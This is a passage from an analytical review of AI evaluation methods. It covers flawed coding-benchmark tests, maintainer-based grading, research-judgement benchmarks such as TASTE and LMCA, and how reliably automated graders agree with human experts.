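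The maintainers rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and the human changes averaged about 90%. METR didn't estimate repair times this time. The maintainers reviewed without the project's usual automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The choice of grader also affects other measures built on the same results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests did the grading, but only about 8 minutes when the maintainers did.

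### Tests that reject correct code

Tests that reject correct code make AI look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

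The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that names the function something else fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three bugs. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

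The 59.4% applies to problems that were hard for o3, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Models did solve some of the flawed problems, however, which is another reason to distrust the scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing a test that requires something nobody could work out from the task may be evidence of memory more than skill.

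METR found far fewer false failures. Its maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found valid work for only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR looked for rejected changes that a maintainer would merge. METR also didn't choose those changes at random.

OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The benchmark had both kinds of error. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The best models had reached 80.3%, more than the roughly 70% of tasks that aren't broken, so they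 must have passed some broken ones.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements its tests assume and a second score on any cleaned-up set of tasks. The second score would show whether the ranking of models depends on the broken tasks.

### Turning a merge decision into a score

Asking maintainers to review every new model's work would be slow, and their verdicts would vary. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, asks them to write down their standards once. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The AI receives a short request and the project's guidelines on testing and style.

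The maintainer decides which criteria are blockers, meaning faults that would stop a merge, and which only affect the quality of an acceptable change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise,

score = weight of the criteria met / total weight

Suppose a task has two blockers, with weights of 5 and 3, and two minor criteria with weights of 1 each. A change that misses only one minor criterion scores 90%, but one that misses only the blocker weighted 3 scores 0, where simple addition would give it 70%. Sadler found that rubrics that just add up marks lack this kind of veto.

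Tests check whether the code works. To avoid false failures like the one in Pylint, an AI model can first adapt the tests to the names used in the submitted code, but a careless adaptation could let a wrong solution pass. The grading system also runs the graded AI's own tests on the original, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes wouldn't have caught the bug. Other checks limit which files the AI may change, and an automated grader judges readability and style.

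Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. Four more solutions, written to score at different levels, test whether the criteria separate good work from bad. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task.

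These checks are thorough, but they depend heavily on which faults the authors and reviewers think of. A more direct test would show maintainers a sample of AI changes without the benchmark's scores, as METR did, and compare their decisions with the benchmark's. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply this figure to false passes in one place and to both kinds of error in another.

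### What version 2.0 changed

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that are clear from the code but not stated in the request. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the AI should fix both.

This is close to what OpenAI counted as a flaw in the SymPy problem, unless, as with vague requests, a competent engineer could work out what is missing. The maintainers are well placed to judge that, but because they know their projects so well, they may overestimate how obvious some requirements are.

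The standard is also stricter than an ordinary merge decision. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviews kept finding subtle faults in the merged code. One automated review found a security vulnerability. Grading the original merged changes by the same criteria would give a human baseline like METR's 68%, and that baseline might be well below 100%.

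| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

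These are average scores, not shares of changes that a maintainer would merge. No change can score more than 100%, so the share of changes that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the average score. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It makes the coding agent Devin and the model SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the model with its score on FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition also tests Anthropic's models inside Devin, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026).

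The new version doesn't obviously favour SWE-2, which fell from third place to sixth among these eight models. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. If Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks, that lead should have shrunk. The comparison can't rule out training towards the general style of the criteria, which would help on both versions.

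Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes the criteria hard for outsiders to examine. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each, according to its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. This is a check on how Cognition runs the benchmark, but not on whether its criteria are right.

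### House style and second drafts

A maintainer may reject working code because it doesn't follow the project's conventions. Lu and colleagues describe what seems to be an example, in which Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to send all warnings through a new function. For warnings of several lines, it used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the same output. Users would see no difference, but the maintainer had made bypassing the function grounds for rejecting the code.

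The rule has a practical purpose. If someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. Another maintainer might still accept the code and fix this later. If two maintainers of the same project separately wrote criteria for the same task, comparing the criteria would show how much of the standard is personal.

House style doesn't explain most of the gap METR found between test scores and maintainers' decisions. Even when METR counted a change as a pass if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the adjusted scores were roughly half the test scores. Some of the rejected changes also had bugs. House style is a stronger objection to the 2025 study, which used two projects with unusually high standards for documentation and testing. METR acknowledges that agents might do better on projects with lower standards.

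A bigger problem is that the agents got no feedback. Human contributors usually revise their work after comments, and OpenAI points out that merged changes often follow long exchanges with maintainers. METR was therefore comparing first drafts by AI with final drafts by people. It doesn't claim that the models couldn't pass review, and a comment as simple as "you forgot to add documentation" might have been enough for them to fix some of the changes. A single verdict is a fair measure of what an agent can do unsupervised, but an agent that needs one comment can get the same verdict as one whose work has to be redone.

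The number of eventual merges would also be misleading, though, because maintainers spend time giving feedback. The 2025 repair estimates suggest that even unmergeable changes could save about half the work, since repairing them took an estimated 42 minutes and the original work took 78. But those estimates leave out the time spent reviewing the AI's code. In a separate METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

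METR suggests comparing how long it takes to produce a finished change with and without AI. FrontierCode could also include a round of feedback and report the scores before and after it. The reviewer would have to write ordinary comments without copying the hidden criteria, or the second score would mostly measure whether the AI can follow a list.

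## Research proposals, arguments and evaluation designs: judging without quick feedback

A maintainer can usually judge a code change by reading it and running the tests, but a research proposal may take months to carry out, and philosophers may never settle some arguments. Several recent evaluations test whether AI models can judge such work, because choosing what to pursue is a large part of research. Most of them compare the model's judgement, such as a score for an argument or a preference between two proposals, with that of a few experts, who also have no answer to look up.

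### METR's November 2026 update

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR works out how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time.

The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

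The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour horizon. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

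METR's update also includes tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR staff scored the designs, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. According to the summary, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That seems to conflict with its report that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

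Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, so both descriptions could be true. If the bar is a minimum standard of design, models could have reached it without producing anything METR wanted to use, because a competently designed evaluation may not be worth running, for example if it repeats an existing test. The descriptions conflict if the bar is usefulness. Either way, the models improved over the year, but the evidence doesn't show that they can supply METR with evaluations.

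The summary also gives no score for evaluations designed by people. METR's staff presumably discard many of their own ideas. Mixing some of the staff's ideas, unlabelled, with the AI designs would show how strict the standard is, as human-written code did when METR asked maintainers what they would merge.

### How TASTE got its labels

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a model sees two proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, so the benchmark does not compare AI-written proposals with human ones.

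Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (the standard of a full-time safety researcher) and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The researchers' first scores showed very little agreement. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement was 49% overall but 68% when the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues attribute this higher agreement to the combination of discussion and confidence. However, agreement with strongly confident researchers was already 59% before the discussions, and each figure comes from only about 70 comparisons, so the rise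 to 68% could be chance.

A pair of proposals entered the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

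The label is therefore one person's opinion, although a colleague had a chance to challenge it. To estimate how well other experts would do, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person behind the label. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so they used scores from two different people. Leaving out ties, the scores agreed with the labels on 77% of 85 pairs. They think this estimate is slightly too low, because people use a five-point scale differently.

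All these judgements were quick. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal, as a reader of *TASTE* calculated on the forum LessWrong. The same reader pointed out that the models used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web. The 77% may therefore reflect first impressions, and a researcher who spent a day checking earlier work might choose differently.

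### What 92 pairs can show

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The worst matched about 41%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives these rough margins:

| Judge | Pairs | Matches with the labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | 85 | 77% | 68–86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92 | 60% | 50–70% |
| Lowest-scoring model | 92 | 41% | 31–51% |

So Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The true margins are wider, because the formula treats the pairs as independent but many share a proposal. If the 92 pairs are only as informative as 46 independent ones, Fable 5's interval widens to 46–74%.

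Picking the best of 19 models makes a high score more likely to be luck. Even if the models' preferences were unrelated to the labels and to each other, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one model would reach 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it gained as much in a harder version of the test, in which it scored one proposal at a time. These gains are some evidence of real skill, though both versions use the same labels.

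Baig and colleagues describe the lowest score, about 41%, as no better than chance. A single model's score has to fall below about 40% before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

If a low score isn't luck, the model's choices tend to be the opposite of the researchers'. Reversing every choice of a model that scores 35% would give 65%, so its choices are more informative about the labels than those of a model that scores 50%. It may, for example, consistently choose ambitious proposals where the researchers preferred practical ones. Low scores are also easier to get because the pairs share proposals. A model that rejects one proposal the researchers loved can get ten pairs wrong, when guessing would have got about five of them right. That lowers its score by more than 5 percentage points.

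A larger set of proposals would narrow the margins of error. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* from 1,099 real research proposals, enough to reduce the margin to about 3 points if each has one independent label. But the labels come from reviewers' assessments, and two committees often reach opposite decisions about the same paper. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of luck, but not the effect of any taste the reviewers share. Experts also judged 327 of the proposals on the proposal alone, which is a useful check because a finished paper reveals much more than its plan.

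### LMCA: scoring arguments that nobody can prove

Some research questions may never be tested by experiment. The safety organisation Redwood Research offers researchers access to LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset for testing whether models can judge arguments about such questions. The motive, according to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, is that much of the work of reducing AI risk has no practical feedback from experiments and relies on the kind of argument found in philosophy.

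LMCA has 560 short texts that each take a position in a field such as decision theory, philosophy or AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against those positions, as Epoch AI describes. Experts rated each argument against a detailed rubric. They didn't have to decide whether the position was true, since an argument can be good even if its conclusion is wrong. The model rates the same arguments, and its score is

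LMCA score = 100 × correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings

A score of 100 is a perfect correlation, and 0 means no relation.

Even a perfect judge would score less than 100, because the experts' ratings partly reflect personal opinion. With 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, more than half of the arguments have only one. If each rating is the argument's quality plus an independent personal error, and two experts' ratings have a correlation of r, a judge who knew the quality exactly would have a correlation of √r with a single expert. When r is 0.5, that judge would score about 71. A model's score therefore means little without the score another expert would get on the same arguments.

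In METR's November update, models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. Their performance is trending upward. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) uses LMCA as an example of rapid progress on work that is hard to check, but suspects that conceptual reasoning is improving more slowly than most other skills.

A rising LMCA score shows that models agree more closely with the experts who rated these arguments. The models could be reasoning better or learning what such experts tend to like. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples) can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual arguments. If a little training is enough, a low score from a model without fine-tuning may understate what it can do. A good test of whether a model has learned to reason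 better or to match experts' preferences would be to train it on ratings from one group of experts and compare its judgments with those of a group with different philosophical views.

### Grading by a measured outcome

Evaluators can avoid relying on expert opinion if they can measure the results of a choice. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Their results could be compared by the script's running time. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

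An evaluator could test a model's choice of experiments in a similar way. Each model would design experiments for a set research task, and the same coding agent would run them all, so differences in the models' programming skill wouldn't affect the score. The score would depend on how much computing power (compute) the experiments needed to reach a given result. If a human expert's experiments needed 100 hours on one chip and the model's needed 50, the model would be twice as efficient as the expert.

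Such a test would have a large advantage over TASTE because a model could do better than the experts. An unusual experiment that most experts would reject could still score well if it worked. On TASTE, a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with the label.

The evaluator would still set the research task in advance, as METR did in its pilot. The test could show whether a model finds an efficient way to answer a question, but not whether the question was worth asking, which is much of what the TASTE researchers had to judge. Grading by outcome is also better suited to research that produces a measurable result at a modest cost. It could take years to learn whether a proposal to study how future AI systems might deceive their developers was worthwhile.

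Citations are a later outcome that can reflect the choice of problem. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduces TastyBench, which ranks papers by citation velocity, the number of new citations per unit of time:

V = dC/dt

where C is the total number of citations and t is time. A model tries to predict which approach will do better. The measure needs no experts, but papers also attract citations because they are fashionable or come from a famous group, and a careful negative result may get few. It replaces the opinion of ten researchers with the habits of a whole field.

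### Poor judgement or a different opinion?

The low scores on TASTE could mean either that models are poor judges of research or that they disagree with a small group of researchers who could be wrong.

Some of the models' errors are hard to defend on either reading. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, which has nothing to do with their quality, the probability that a model gave for its preference changed by up to 25 percentage points. The models also favoured proposals that answered the research question closely, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so this is about three more correct choices.

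Giving the models examples of the researchers' preferences raised some scores, but the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model could do well on TASTE that way without becoming better at judging research.

The researchers' own disagreements support the second reading. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the causes of disagreement:

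| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

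Discussion can correct a misreading but can't show whether a technique will generalise, and experiments can't determine how much novelty is worth. All ten researchers came from two organisations, a fellowship programme and a research centre, so they may share assumptions that other safety researchers would reject.

The evidence partly fits both readings. Models make clear mistakes when they compare proposals, but we can't tell from their scores how much worse a laboratory's research would be if it followed their choices.

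Finding out would mean carrying out the proposals, preferably those on which models and researchers disagree most. TASTE is based on human-written proposals that each assume four months' work by one or two people, with up to $15,000 of compute a month. At that rate, testing all 50 proposals would take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of compute. Short pilot studies would take less time and money. If the researchers and the models first wrote down what they expected each pilot to find, the results would test the 23% of disagreements that concern facts.

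### What this means for automating AI research

Estimates of how far AI can speed up AI research depend heavily on whether it can speed up judgement, because the slowest remaining step limits the whole project. Suppose judgement takes 20% of a project's time and AI makes everything else, such as coding, ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its original time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time at all, the project would be only five times as fast. A model that people trust to choose between proposals could remove that limit.

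Better judgement could also save more than the time it takes. If a laboratory has a fixed amount of compute, making its experiments twice as efficient is like doubling that compute. A poor choice of project can waste months of very fast work.

METR's assessments of Anthropic's Mythos models show the same divide. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, however, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) found the later Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR thought full automation of AI research and development unlikely, but stressed its uncertainty. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI's David Owen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a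 different test, InnovationEval, summarising the early evidence as "No".

Forecasters disagree about how long this will last. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour research job. They don't show that progress on messier work is slow because, as Todd argues, a skill can lag far behind and still improve quickly. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify.

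Access to a company's internal evidence doesn't settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined such evidence and, according to Newsroom America, concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the judgement.

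## Automated graders measured against experts

GDPval's automated grader came fairly close to agreeing with experts as often as they agreed with each other, but the Remote Labor Index's passed more than twice as much work from newer models as people did. Before replacing an expert with an automated grader, an evaluator needs to know whether the grader disagrees with experts more than experts disagree with each other.

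### RAND's test of five grader designs

At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of building an automated grader. They used four collections of work that people had already scored:

| Collection | Work | Human scores used as the standard |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 argumentative essays by school pupils | 1 to 6, from two or three expert graders |
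| BioTAQ | 48 AI answers about biology techniques | Points for up to 22 items, averaged over three biologists |
| TwistDNA | 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA from a supplier | 0 to 6, from one biologist |
| HarmBench | 596 AI replies to harmful requests | 0 to 3, the sum of three people's verdicts |

In the simplest design, called single rubric, a model receives the experts' rubric and gives one score. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples. In the list-of-items design, a model judges each item in a separate request, and the points are added up. Criteria decomposition splits a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria. In prompt optimisation, software searches for the instructions that produce the smallest error on practice examples written and scored by AI models.

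The researchers measured the average gap between the grader's score and the human score, as a share of the scale. On TwistDNA's scale, an error of 3.8% is just under a quarter of a point. These are the errors for GPT-4.1, one of five models they tested:

| Design | PERSUADE | BioTAQ | TwistDNA | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
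| List of items | Not tested | 14.4% | 8.6% | Not tested |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | Not tested | Not tested | 23.5% |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |

The single rubric was the best design or close to it on every collection. Its lead over most of the others was too small to mean much on the essays and biology answers, but the elaborate designs sometimes failed badly. Dev and colleagues suggest that prompt optimisation fitted the practice examples too closely and that metaprompting added noise. Some prompts may also not have worked as intended. With prompt optimisation, four of the five models had the same error on TwistDNA, which suggests that they were all giving the same scores. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these prompts than against complex designs in general. Smaller models sometimes did better with a list of items, which cut Claude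 3.5 Haiku's error on BioTAQ from 26.3% to 15.5%.

The report's main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single-rubric graders with weaker models that used the same design. On HarmBench the weaker model was Prometheus, an older model trained for grading, with an error of 34.6%. On TwistDNA it was the small GPT-4.1 nano, with an error of 12.9%. The reduction therefore measures the benefit of a better model. The evidence for simpler designs comes from comparing designs within one model, as in the table.

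Dev and colleagues also ran a small test with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with little training in biology each graded all 48 BioTAQ answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, though the biology difference could easily be chance. Grading 47 essays cost $300 for a person and about 19 cents for the model.

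Dev and colleagues recommend using automated graders to replace or support non-experts in large evaluations. Their study is weaker evidence for replacing experts, because it treats experts' scores as correct and doesn't compare the grader's error with the difference between two experts' scores. That comparison would be easy to add, since BioTAQ has three biologists' scores for every answer. A grader can also have a small average error and still produce a useless ranking, as happened with the physics essays in Yeadon and colleagues' study.

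### Clearer rubrics, but no closer to people

Evaluators often use a panel of automated graders and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the rubric is unclear. If that is right, evaluators could find and fix the unclear parts without paying experts. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment* with three Claude models and two small models from OpenAI and Google.

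The test material consisted of news summaries, chatbot replies and medical conversations from HealthBench, all of which people had already graded. Five automated graders first applied 75 criteria to a fifth of the material. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote 23 of the most disputed criteria, using the disputed examples and the automated graders' reasons. As a control, it rewrote 23 other criteria in the same way. It never saw the human grades. The five automated graders then scored the rest of the material with each version of the rubrics.

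Han and Kim measured agreement among the graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea of kappa to more than two graders and to ordered scores. For the summaries, they measured agreement with experts by Kendall's tau, which is higher when two sets of scores put more pairs in the same order. These are the results for the summaries:

| Rubric | Agreement among graders (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
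|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the graders by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Their agreement with experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small gain or loss is still possible. On the chatbot replies and medical conversations, neither kind of agreement changed enough to count as an effect under the rules Han and Kim set beforehand. The test was weak for HealthBench because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of its items.

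Graders can agree more with each other without agreeing more with the experts. Suppose, for example, that a rubric asks for a "concise" summary, which some graders take to mean short and others take to mean free of repetition. If the editor changes this to "no more than three sentences", the graders will agree with each other. But if the experts cared about repetition, the graders will now agree on the wrong standard. Without human grades, an editor has no way to determine which reading is right.

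Shared mistakes also make a panel's majority verdict less accurate, even though they make the graders agree more often. Suppose five graders give pass-or-fail verdicts and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree only 58% of the time, but the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

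Before the main experiment, Han and Kim found two automated graders making the same mistake. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of questions, although according to Haiku's own explanation such a reply should fail.

### Dropping criteria instead of rewriting them

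*CalibratedRubric*, which Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, also looks for criteria on which automated graders disagree, but it removes them. It estimates how consistently graders can apply a criterion with the formula

measurability = (outputs on which all graders agree + 1) / (outputs graded + 2)

If the graders are unanimous on 17 of 20 outputs, the criterion scores 18/22, or 0.82. If they are unanimous on 15, it scores 0.73. The strictest version keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. On JudgmentBench's legal texts, this filter raised the kappa between the graders' majority verdicts and the human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743.

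The two results don't conflict, because the studies measured different things. Han and Kim compared graders with people on the same material before and after the change. Chen and colleagues calculated the higher kappa only on the criteria that were left, so it could rise without any improvement in grading, just as an exam's average mark rises when the hardest questions are removed. Removing a criterion is still worthwhile if it was badly written, but harmful if it covered something the lawyers cared about, such as whether an argument persuades. Comparing total scores with the lawyers' overall preferences, before and after the removal, would show whether it did more good than harm.

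On legal work, a criterion's measurability may be a weak guide to how well the graders match people on it, since the correlation between the two was only 0.127. The correlation was over 0.55 on financial reports, but there an AI model supplied the verdicts treated as correct. The graders were also more lenient than people on the legal texts, marking criteria as met 56–63% of the time, while people did so 47% of the time. Selecting criteria on which the graders agree can't remove leniency that they all share.

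*CalibratedRubric* then chooses the criteria that best tell AI systems apart. In the simplest version of its model, a criterion that a system meets with probability p provides information in proportion to p(1 − p), so a criterion with a 50% chance of being met provides about five times as much information as one with a 95% chance. On one set of financial tasks, 49 criteria chosen for their information reproduced a reference ranking as well as 131 chosen at random. This reduces the amount of grading needed, but the method would give almost no weight to a safety criterion that nearly every system meets, even though a rare failure on it could be the most important result.

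### Examples, machine-written criteria and partial credit

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how the wording of criteria affects automated graders' agreement with people. The benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Nine experts graded 303 reports from three AI research agents, and the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with those of automated graders using macro-F1, the same measure as HealthBench.

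Adding short examples to a criterion, such as a study or policy that would satisfy it, raised macro-F1 by 1 to 3 points. Having an AI model expand the criteria lowered it by 19 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues think the expansion changed what the criteria meant or emphasised. Han and Kim's experiment supports this explanation. They told a model to rewrite whole rubrics without adding anything new, and agreement with people hardly changed. The harm therefore seems to come more from what a model adds than from having a model do the writing.

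Allowing a third verdict, "partially satisfied", lowered macro-F1 from 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57. Part of the drop is expected, because guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and about 0.33 with three. After a rough correction for guessing, the best result still falls from 0.52 to 0.35. Partial credit makes grading less reliable, but without it a nearly complete answer counts the same as a missing one.

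A small set of human grades can settle questions that agreement among graders leaves open. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, fixed the rubric's interpretation once, made the grader cite evidence from each text, and used 200 human-scored examples to adjust its scores to the human scale. On school essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scores from 0.44 to 0.71, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. In that comparison only the new method used the 200 scores, but further tests suggest that the adjustment alone doesn't explain the gain. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B graded summaries, however, a simpler checklist agreed with people better than the new method did.

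### Position, length and a model's own style

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 automated graders, including leading models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, a standard set of comparisons that people have judged, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdicts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie.

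The researchers also showed each pair in both orders to see whether position affected the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, within 0.2 percentage points of an even split. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, chose its favoured position about 69% of the time. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, was about 8 points away from an even split. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a strong position bias but gave very consistent verdicts on repeated tests, so repeating a comparison in the same order would not have revealed the bias. Judging every pair in both orders cancels the bias on average but doubles the cost.

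The evidence on whether graders favour longer responses is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found that, for every grader, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its graders preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. It also included pairs in which one response had added filler and pairs in which one had lost content. Claude and GPT-4o penalised the filler but still rewarded completeness, whereas the other graders preferred the longer response in both cases. This test separates length from useful content, which neither a correlation nor JudgmentBench's length check could do.

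A grader may also favour its own style. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests models that can grade images as well as text, found that models tended to score their own responses higher. In *Judging the Judges*, this preference varied between models. Higher scores alone don't prove bias, because a model's own responses may be better. Experts would need to grade the same responses to show whether the model's scores are too high.

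### When the rubric becomes a training reward

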